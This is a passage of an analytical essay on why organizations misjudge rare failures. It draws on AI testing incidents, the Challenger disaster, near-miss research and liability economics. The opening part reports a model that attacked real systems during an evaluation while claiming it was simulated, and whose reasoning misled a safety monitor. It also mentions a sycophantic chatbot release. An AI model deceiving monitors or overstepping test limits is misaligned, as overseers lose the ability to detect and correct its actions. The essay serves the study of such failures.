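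In July, Anthropic had cited that last case as a reason for "cautious optimism" because the research model was the newest of the three. But when researchers restarted the model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. Stopping may have been luck, and a single outcome, whether good or bad, can mislead a reviewer.

The models' explanations could also mislead the software that monitored their actions. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only what it had done and seen, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had apparently misled the monitor too.

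Anthropic had some warning of this. Earlier reports on its models had described milder cases of biased reasoning and recklessness, but people can come to accept familiar problems, which sociologists call normalization of deviance. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed anything this serious, and they had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

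A more specific warning came from two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had trained. One was trained on tasks that were impossible to complete properly, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The other, trained without these tasks, did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this second version much more usable, and weak evidence suggested that the impossible tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released the second version, a choice it now regards as a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

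The company now asks its testing partners to verify before each evaluation that the environment is isolated, to state which systems are off limits, and to monitor runs as they happen. Partners should also check that every exercise can be solved, because a model that cannot complete its task is more likely to look for a way around the rules.

### Would more testing have helped?

OpenAI gave a warning less weight than favorable data. Cruise's software classified an unfamiliar collision as a familiar type. Anthropic and Irregular relied on a barrier that nobody had checked. Better testing would have helped in all three cases, though more in some than in others.

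The open connection was the easiest fault to find. Someone only had to check whether the test machines could reach the internet, without predicting how the models would behave. At OpenAI, a sycophancy test might have caught the problem, and staff already knew about the risk. They could also have delayed the update until they understood what was bothering the testers.

Cruise's fault is the hardest to test for, because a car can hit a person in so many ways that no list will include them all. Keeping the car still whenever the software has lost track of someone nearby might work better, because it would cover cases that no engineer had imagined. But cars would then block traffic more often, and some would probably be hit from behind.

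Anthropic's failure also partly resembles OpenAI's. When Anthropic chose between the two versions of Mythos 5, it had a weak sign of trouble and clear evidence of what people preferred. OpenAI had made much the same choice about a year earlier. In both cases, the preference was easy to observe, while the possible harm was uncertain and would mostly fall on other people.

### The limits of a company's own review

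All three accounts come from the companies involved or from firms they hired, and they differ in how much a reader can check. OpenAI's provides the least detail, with no count of the testers who had doubts and no quotes from what they wrote before the launch. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, so its account of what people at Cruise knew, and when, rests partly on messages from that night. But it did not interview the regulators, and it could not establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. The law firm's clients also included General Motors, Cruise's majority owner. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at GM.

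Admissions that embarrass a company are generally more believable than explanations that excuse it. OpenAI had little to gain from revealing that it had overruled its testers. Anthropic's July explanation made its models look better by putting most of the blame on the test setup. The company publicly corrected that explanation less than six weeks later, for which it deserves some credit. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis of the most worrying case.

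Irregular was still running its own investigation at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate all four incidents. METR can interview employees and examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

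## Do people give rare failures too little weight or too much?

The companies in these cases mostly underestimated the harm, but cases that people investigate because something went wrong will tend to fit that pattern. Experiments can measure how people weigh rare events whether or not those events happen. Two of the best-known findings seem to conflict. People give too much weight to small probabilities they read about, and too little to rare events they learn about through experience.

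### Rare events on paper

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. It assumes that they multiply the value of each outcome by a *decision weight*, which can differ from the outcome's probability. Someone may know that an outcome has a 1% chance of happening and still act as if it were more likely.

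In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and γ measures the distortion. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. For losses they estimated γ at about 0.69, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4% and a 90% chance a weight of only about 77%. A manager who reads that a system has a 1% chance of losing $1 million might therefore pay up to about $40,000 to remove a risk that costs $10,000 on average. (This leaves out the theory's separate assumptions about how people value money.)

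### Rare events in experience

For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 Israeli students to make a series of choices between two options. In one problem, the safe option always lost 3 points. The gamble had a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise lost nothing, so it was slightly worse on average.

Half the students read these odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, one for each option, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that option. They could press as often as they liked before choosing once for real money, at two cents a point. Most stopped early, with a median of 15 presses across all six problems.

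Among the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons. The second group's choices depended heavily on what they happened to see. All 12 students who drew the big loss less often than its true probability implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. With 25 people in each group, a single problem is weak evidence, but the difference went in the predicted direction in all six problems and was statistically significant in five.

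Psychologists call this difference the *description-experience gap*. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) later analyzed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. On average, the share of people choosing a given option differed by 9.7 percentage points between the two conditions. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and nearly disappeared when both were risky.

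That last result may matter for how an organization frames a launch decision. A committee that compares a new AI system with doing nothing is choosing between a risky option and an apparently safe one, the kind of choice in which experience misled people most. If it compares the system with the human process it would replace, which also sometimes fails, both options are risky. The people in these experiments weren't reviewing AI systems, so it is only a guess that the second comparison would help.

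### Why experience misleads

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a failure has probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. If the failure has a 1% chance of occurring on each trial, the chance of seeing none in 50 trials is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

Suppose that 100 teams each run 50 tests on a system that fails 1% of the time. About 61 teams see no failures and may conclude that the system never fails. About 30 see one failure and estimate the rate at 2%. The remaining 9 see at least two and estimate 4% or more. The average of all 100 estimates is correct, but most teams guess too low and a minority guess much too high.

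Teams that see no failures can also misjudge their severity. A student who never drew the 32-point loss did not know it existed, so could not have said how bad the gamble's worst outcome was. Wulff and colleagues found that people missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

Outside the laboratory, people may also not notice a failure when it happens. If failures occur in 1% of trials and the teams recognize only one in ten of them, the rate they can observe falls to 0.1%, and the chance that a team sees none in 50 trials rises to 95%. Wells Fargo's wrongful refusals went unnoticed for years.

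According to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013), Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling explains the whole gap, because people see rare events less often than the true odds imply. If so, people who have seen rare events at their true frequency should make the same choices as people who have read the odds.

People who learn the odds from experience generally still choose differently from people who are told them, even when sampling error is reduced or removed. Wulff and colleagues collected experiments that did this, for example by making people draw many times or by ensuring that the draws matched the true odds exactly. The gap between the two groups' choices ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 percentage points, with a weighted average of 14.8. This is higher than the overall average of 9.7, but the two averages come from different sets of studies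 and problems, so the difference doesn't show that removing the error widened the gap. Wulff and colleagues also looked at individual trials in which people happened to see nearly the right frequencies, and found a gap in five of the six problems with enough data. They concluded that small samples were the largest cause of the gap but not the only one.

The rest is harder to explain. One possible explanation is recency, the tendency to give recent outcomes more weight than earlier ones. A rare event has usually not happened lately, so recency would lead people to give it too little weight. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of students' draws predicted 75% of their final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. But of 21 later tests that Wulff and colleagues counted, ten found recency, nine found none and two found the opposite.

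*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) summarizes a pattern from earlier human experiments, called the wavy recency effect, in which people act as if a rare event is less likely just after it has happened. This effect is strongest about three trials later. Their sensitivity to the event then rises, peaks 12 to 15 trials after it, and falls again. The trials were rounds of a computer game, so they can't be converted into weeks or months after a real incident.

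### News, dread and vivid outcomes

Other habits of thought push people toward overestimating rare failures. In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman described one, *availability*, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1970s American study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues, participants judged that accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases actually killed more than ten times as many. Accidents get more news coverage, and each one makes a story that people remember.

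A manager who remembers the Air Canada ruling may therefore check a new chatbot's refund answers closely but pay little attention to an internal calculation like the one at Wells Fargo. Availability raises people's estimates for failures that made the news and can leave their estimates for other failures as low as before.

People also fear some risks more than their death tolls would suggest. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic found that two groups of traits explained much of the difference. The first, *dread*, covers risks that feel uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfairly distributed. The second covers risks that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Asked to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th.

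The public's ranking is not necessarily a mistake. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths in an ordinary year, which is a poor measure of risk for a technology whose worst accident may not have happened yet. People who dread a catastrophe may be accounting for rare, extreme accidents, though dread is a poor guide to how large that risk is. AI systems often have several traits from both of Slovic's groups, so people may overestimate some of their risks even when the statistics are reassuring.

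The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more extreme reaction in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When an outcome provokes strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Sunstein cited an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. People would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20 at the same odds, they would pay $1 and $18, which is much closer to what the odds justify. The payments were hypothetical, but something similar could happen in a review meeting. People who have pictured a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm may react much the same way whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

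### After people see an algorithm make mistakes

If people overreact to vivid failures, they might also give up on a useful system too quickly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments. In the largest, 1,036 people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They could earn a bonus based on either their own forecast or a statistical model's. The model's forecasts were off by about 4 ranks on average, and the participants' by about 8.

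Before choosing, some participants saw how the model had done on ten practice forecasts, some saw how they had done themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data, gives the number of people in each group who then chose the model:

| What participants had seen | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own forecasts | 60% (157 of 261) |
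| The model's forecasts | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 42% (106 of 255) |

Seeing the model's mistakes put people off using it, even though most of those who saw both its forecasts and their own had seen it do better. Seeing their own larger mistakes had no significant effect. Part of the reason may be that they expected too much of the model. Participants who had seen no forecasts thought it would get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6.

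"Aversion" is a strong word for this result. With the groups combined, 57% of people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had, so seeing it perform changed the choice of about one person in seven. The model's errors were also frequent and modest, so the experiment shows more about how people react to ordinary errors than about how they react to a single disastrous failure, after which switching a system off may well be right.

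Later research suggests that the reaction depends on what people are used to. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm had missed 16 of 30 students who went on to fail. When participants read that colleges normally used human officers, they rated the algorithm's mistake 0.78 points worse on a six-point scale than the same mistake by an officer. When they read that algorithms were normal, the difference shrank to 0.31.

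Some experiments find little or no aversion to AI. In a preregistered experiment in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people evaluating answers to economic questions did not systematically favor the human ones. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people revised their view 10.7% of the time on the task right after AI advice had contradicted a firm belief of theirs, compared with 22.0% in other cases. But adjusting for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations reduced that gap to less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

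People can also react too weakly to AI errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew a diagram correctly. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool had kept the same success rates, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. From one error to five, its value fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain why they bid so little for the most reliable version, but not why the number of errors affected their bids so little.

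Two reviews of this research also report mixed results. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied by context and was changing quickly. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants fit that account.

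With today's chatbots, too much trust may be the more common problem, at least when people can't check the answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

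### When to expect each error

People are most likely to underestimate a rare failure when they judge a system by its own short, uneventful record, especially if failures are hard to notice. Optus had such a record, with fifteen successful firewall upgrades before the outage. Even if all fifteen had used the risky procedure, and each had carried a 5% chance of an outage, there would have been a 46% chance of seeing no outage at all.

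People are more likely to overestimate the risk of a rare failure soon after a publicized one, when the victim is easy to picture, or when they know the risk only from a written warning. They also judge an unfamiliar system more harshly than the process it replaces if they notice its mistakes but have stopped noticing those of the old process.

The same organization can give a rare failure too much weight at first and too little later. Before launch, staff who read a small probability in a risk assessment may overweight it. A period without trouble can soon lead them to underweight it. In one experiment, people who had read the odds initially preferred a certain loss of 1 to a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, but they preferred the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. After a real failure, staff may give the risk more weight again, but perhaps only for that kind of failure. Aesthetify's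 corrections to its chatbot, for example, dealt with a single German word.

### From individuals to organizations

The sampling arithmetic applies to a company as much as to a student, because it depends only on the number of trials and the failure rate. The psychological findings are less certain to apply. The experiments used small sums and individuals working alone, and they usually counted an event as rare if its probability was 20% or less, whereas a serious AI failure might happen once in a million uses. Wulff and colleagues found that the gap grew as events became rarer, at least when one option was safe, but they had no data on events as rare as that. Kahneman and Tversky warned that people either ignore or exaggerate highly unlikely events, so their formula is unreliable for such events.

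Higher stakes may not close the gap. Wulff and colleagues found no sign that it depended on whether participants' pay was tied to their choices, although laboratory bonuses are tiny compared with a manager's. Practice helped somewhat, as the gap was smaller later in a series of problems.

Within an organization, some people learn about a risk from reports and others from experience. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents read that figure, while doctors also remember their own patients. A doctor who has vaccinated 5,000 children has a 70% chance of never having seen a seizure caused by the vaccine. For the same reason, a risk officer who reads incident reports and an engineer who has run an AI system for a year could disagree about how dangerous the system is, without either being careless.

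Unlike the students, an organization can pool what its people see. A team that runs 50 tests has a 61% chance of missing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. If ten such teams combine their results, the chance that all 500 tests miss it is below 1%. But pooling helps only if the team that sees the failure recognizes and reports it, and the person who rates the system's risk takes the report seriously.

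## Why do warnings inside an organization fail to change its judgment?

An organization can receive a clear report of a problem and still rate its severity as low. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-documented example. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. On 28 January 1986, gas escaped through one of these joints, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

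### How damage became normal

The designers had not intended the shuttle's O-rings to erode. When engineers found erosion after the second flight, in 1981, they studied it, decided that the joint still had a safe margin, and let the flights continue. They then treated similar damage on later flights as expected, and accepting slightly worse damage took only a small extension of the same argument. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

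Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, though she had expected to find that they broke the rules to keep the shuttle on schedule. Engineers reported the damage, reviewers discussed it, and the reviews ended in documented decisions to accept the risk.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how officials reasoned about damage on one flight. Gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for. The crack means the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

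The night before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended waiting until the booster joints reached 53°F, the temperature on the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged the evidence because gas had also leaked past a joint's sealing ring on a warm day, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damage. The commission that investigated the accident also looked at the undamaged flights, and found that only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had shown heat damage to the rings, while every colder launch had. NASA and Thiokol already had these figures, but nobody had put them together.

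Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine that NASA was approving. Then inspectors found cracked turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, with no margin, even though about two-thirds of the blade sets that ran longer had cracks. Officials also argued that no engine had ever failed, because they counted only a complete fracture as a failure and inspectors could replace cracked blades between flights.

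Feynman conceded that this last argument might be correct, but it reclassified the cracks from a flight safety problem to a maintenance problem without making the blades any stronger.

### Estimates a thousand times apart

Working engineers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers' estimates were as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

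The shuttle's clean record could not show whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk. NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle before Challenger's last launch. The chance of such a record was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so it was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure.

Other evidence supported the engineers. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought great care might bring the rate for a mature rocket slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no people. They wrote that with a crew aboard, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

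NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011. The chance of losing two or more was about 39% at the failure rate engineers had estimated and about one in a million at the rate managers had estimated.

The disagreement was not simply between engineers and managers, however. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

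| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The Marshall engineers reported to the managers, whose figure was more than 300 times lower than theirs.

### Lucky escapes that look like success

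A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, often because of luck. Each flight that returned with an eroded O-ring was a near miss, but NASA recorded it as a successful mission.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people generally make this mistake. Participants, who included students and NASA employees and contractors, rated the manager of a spacecraft project. In the scenario, as described in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011), the manager had skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw because of time pressure. In one version the mission went well. In another the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft could still send its data because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft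 was lost.

Participants rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the success, and significantly worse after the failure, even though the manager's decisions were the same in all three versions. If anything, they should have rated the manager similarly after the near miss and the failure, because the flaw turned out to be real in both cases.

These judgments can affect careers. Dillon and Tinsley's summary in *Management Insights* (2008) reports that participants thought the lucky manager deserved promotion more than the unlucky one. In *Bold or reckless?* (2020), people compared an employee whose risk had turned out well with a colleague who had avoided the risk. On a scale where 50% meant both were equally likely to be promoted, the average rating was 79.0% in favor of the risk-taker. Participants also thought the risk-taker was much less likely to be laid off. A company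 that promotes people this way could end up with managers who have learned from their own luck that warnings are exaggerated.

Near misses also change what people do next. In a second set of studies, participants ran the daily operations of a Mars rover and decided whether to drive when a dust storm might damage its wheels. In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, everyone saw data on past failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often and felt safer doing so.

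Expertise gives limited protection against misjudging risk after a near miss. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) studied members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. According to Newswise, people in both groups who had experienced a near miss bought less flood insurance than those who had not, and some bought none.

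People's response to a near miss depends on its details and how they interpret it. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people took fewer precautions against a hurricane after reading about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences, but not after reading about one with obvious negative details. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, varied the interpretation and found that people took more risks when they saw the event as a disaster that did not occur than when they saw it as one that almost happened.

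Airlines show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In data from 1990 to 2007, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that US carriers improved after accidents and after near misses with obvious dangers, but not after near misses that looked harmless. According to Newswise, Madsen urged airlines to look for events that the industry once considered unacceptable and now regards as normal.

A near miss has no effect on a rating if nobody reports it. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* (2022) surveyed 349 nurses and found that only 33% correctly recognized a near miss, and 50.7% said they rarely or never reported one. Nurses interviewed for *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* (2021) said they had sent in detailed reports and never heard what happened to them, and some concluded that reporting was pointless.

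### When a near miss should be reassuring

Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes rational. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) argues that this depends on what people already know. A rise in near misses is alarming if they know that one in five turns into an accident, but if they don't know the ratio, every near miss without an accident is evidence that accidents are unlikely.

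Suppose an engineer thinks a fault leads to disaster either 1 time in 5 or 1 time in 500, and the fault then occurs 20 times without a disaster. The chance of that is about 1% if the first figure is right and 96% if the second is. The engineer should now strongly favor the second figure, and a colleague who treats the twentieth harmless fault as a new reason for alarm is making a mistake.

This calculation assumes that the 20 events resemble each other and the next one. Neither assumption held for the O-rings, because the damage varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, and Challenger launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle. The calculation also doesn't fully explain the experiments. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were rationally updating their estimates, but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the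 probability of failure.

Sandman adds that investigators who search for ignored warnings after an accident nearly always find some. Engineers Ireland repeats an argument by Tinsley and colleagues that drivers' complaints about uncontrolled acceleration were near misses that preceded a fatal car crash in 2009. To show the complaints were a real warning, we would also need to know how many drivers complained about cars that turned out to be safe.

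### Learning from very few events

If serious failures are rare, an organization cannot wait for enough of them to calculate a rate. James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), suggested two alternatives.

An organization that has only a few events to learn from can study each one in more depth. A single failure involves many decisions, and people from different departments will notice different things. Staff can also learn from a decision before anyone knows how it turned out, for example by asking who objected and what happened to the objection.

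The organization can also add near misses and hypothetical events to its record. March and colleagues distinguished near-histories, such as two aircraft that almost collide, from hypothetical histories, which people construct by changing some detail of the past. They reasoned that what happened is only one of many things that could have happened, so it deserves less weight than people usually give it. A team that fixed an AI system's billing fault after two days could work out what the fault would have cost over 200 days and record both figures.

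March and colleagues recognized that a near-collision is ambiguous, because it shows both that the danger is real and that the safeguards worked. When people imagine how events could have gone, they can choose assumptions that lead to the conclusion they want. A group may also agree on a wrong explanation. NASA's officials agreed on what the O-ring damage meant, which made their error harder to correct.

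### When a low rating pays

The explanations so far assume that people want an accurate rating, but a low rating can be profitable, particularly when other people would suffer the harm. Economists call such harm an *externality*. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing failures like Wells Fargo's, which mostly hurt borrowers.

Lawsuits can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns. Steven Shavell analyzed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Suppose a start-up has $20 million and sells an AI system with a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million of harm. For $1 million a year, it could reduce that chance to 0.2%. The precaution would prevent $4 million of harm a year on average, so it is worthwhile for society. But the start-up can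 never lose more than $20 million, so the precaution would save it only $160,000 a year on average, and it has a financial reason to refuse.

Liability rules can reduce the problem slightly. If the start-up were liable only when it had been careless, taking the precaution would protect it from paying anything and save it $200,000 a year on average, which is still far less than $1 million. Shavell also noted that such companies have less reason to buy liability insurance, since the insurer would partly be paying damages they could never have paid themselves.

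The cap particularly distorts judgments of severity. A $50 million disaster and a $500 million one would both bankrupt the start-up, so it has no financial reason to find out which its system could cause.

The cap seldom matters for a large bank or technology company, which could pay for most failures. It matters more whether victims will notice the harm, trace it to the company and sue. Limited liability also protects shareholders, who can lose what they invested but not their other property. Managers may lose a bonus or a job.

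Murphy and Matthews argue in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (2026) that teams building AI systems have strong incentives to call risks manageable, because a high risk rating can delay a launch or require spending on extra controls. The delay and spending affect a team within weeks, whereas a rare failure may happen after its members have moved to other jobs. Murphy and Matthews base this on research about organizations in general and did not measure how AI teams rate their own products.

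One proposal is to replace general impressions with 64 factors that someone can check. For example, a team would state on a form whether anyone had tested a system for bias, not just how likely a bias incident was. The team could still give a misleading answer, but a reviewer can ask to see the test results, which makes that answer much easier to disprove than an optimistic guess.

Self-interest can also push ratings up. A compliance officer may take the blame if an approved system fails and gain little if it succeeds, so rating everything high-risk is safer for the officer.

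### Telling error from self-interest

Feynman offered two explanations for NASA managers' estimate that the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000. They might have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep funding NASA. Or they might have "sincerely believed it to be true" (quoted in Laboratorium, 2003), which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers. Better information would correct an honest mistake but do little about a deliberate understatement of the risk.

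If raters have the same information, but those who would be hurt by a high rating give lower ratings than the others, their interests are probably part of the cause. The engine failure estimates Feynman reported roughly fit this pattern, because the outside consultant was the most pessimistic and the manufacturer's engineers were far more confident than Marshall's. But there were only four sources, and they also had different information.

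*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports a field experiment with auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. They achieved this without better instruments, so most of the false readings were evidently not honest mistakes. However, the chance of a rare disaster is harder to measure than pollution, so a risk assessor has more room to be sincerely wrong.

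The reverse comparison gives people new information while keeping their interests the same. If a team raises its rating after seeing a colleague's incident report, it probably had not known about the problem. If a team already knew and left its rating unchanged, ignorance cannot be the reason, but normalization of deviance could be.

Managers who describe a system as low-risk but buy extra insurance against its failure, or warn their families not to use it, probably don't believe it is. Internal messages can also reveal such doubts, but outsiders usually see them only after an inquiry or a lawsuit.

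Often both causes operate. Tinsley attributes the failure to learn from near misses sometimes to dysfunctional leadership, but also to more basic psychology. They can reinforce each other, because people who would benefit from a low severity rating examine the arguments for it less critically and may come to believe them. OpenAI's staff had a commercial reason to trust the good user ratings for the flattering version of GPT-4o, but they may also have found them more convincing than testers' vague unease.

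### Organizations that welcome bad news

Some organizations do act on small warnings. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began studying US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. The researchers called these *high-reliability organizations*. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, in *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), wrote that people in such organizations are preoccupied with failure and treat a small error as a sign that something larger may be wrong.

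In their best-known example, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted all airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day, the seaman received a commendation at a formal ceremony. The nurses who never heard back about their reports had instead learned that reporting was not valued.

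US aviation routinely rewards people for reporting safety problems. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it.

It is less certain that these practices explain the good records, because the Berkeley researchers chose organizations that were already safe. To show that a preoccupation with failure prevents accidents, they would also have needed to look for it in comparable organizations that had many accidents.

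Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined US control of nuclear weapons, which had also avoided catastrophe. Sagan found a series of dangerous near misses, which officials who feared blame had often played down or learned the wrong lessons from. His findings supported the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other quickly.

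Nancy Leveson and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), objected that reliability and safety are different things. An accident can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. After one collision, for example, a Cruise robotaxi began a normal pull-over maneuver, which was the wrong response to that collision. Leveson and colleagues also argued that the organizations in the Berkeley studies used well-understood technology that changed slowly, so their crews had time to learn what normal operation looked like.

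AI developers have much less time than aircraft carrier crews, since they may replace a model within months. They also receive far more weak signals. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and users flag one in 100,000 as strange, staff receive 10,000 reports daily and cannot stop the service for each one. Carrier crews also protect themselves when they search for a loose tool, whereas a developer's mistakes mostly harm people outside the company. Thanking staff who report problems and telling them what happened next would be easier to copy, because it depends on none of these conditions.

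## Why can a good record hide most of the expected harm?

An organization that takes every warning seriously can still misjudge a rare failure, because there may have been no warnings yet. A clean record limits how often a system can plausibly fail, but the limit is looser than it seems, and the record doesn't limit how much harm each failure could do.

### What zero failures can prove

As in the example of the teams that each ran 50 tests, a system that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent tests in a row. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

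(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. This result is called the *rule of three*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 failures per 10,000 uses. If people use the system a million times a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean tests.

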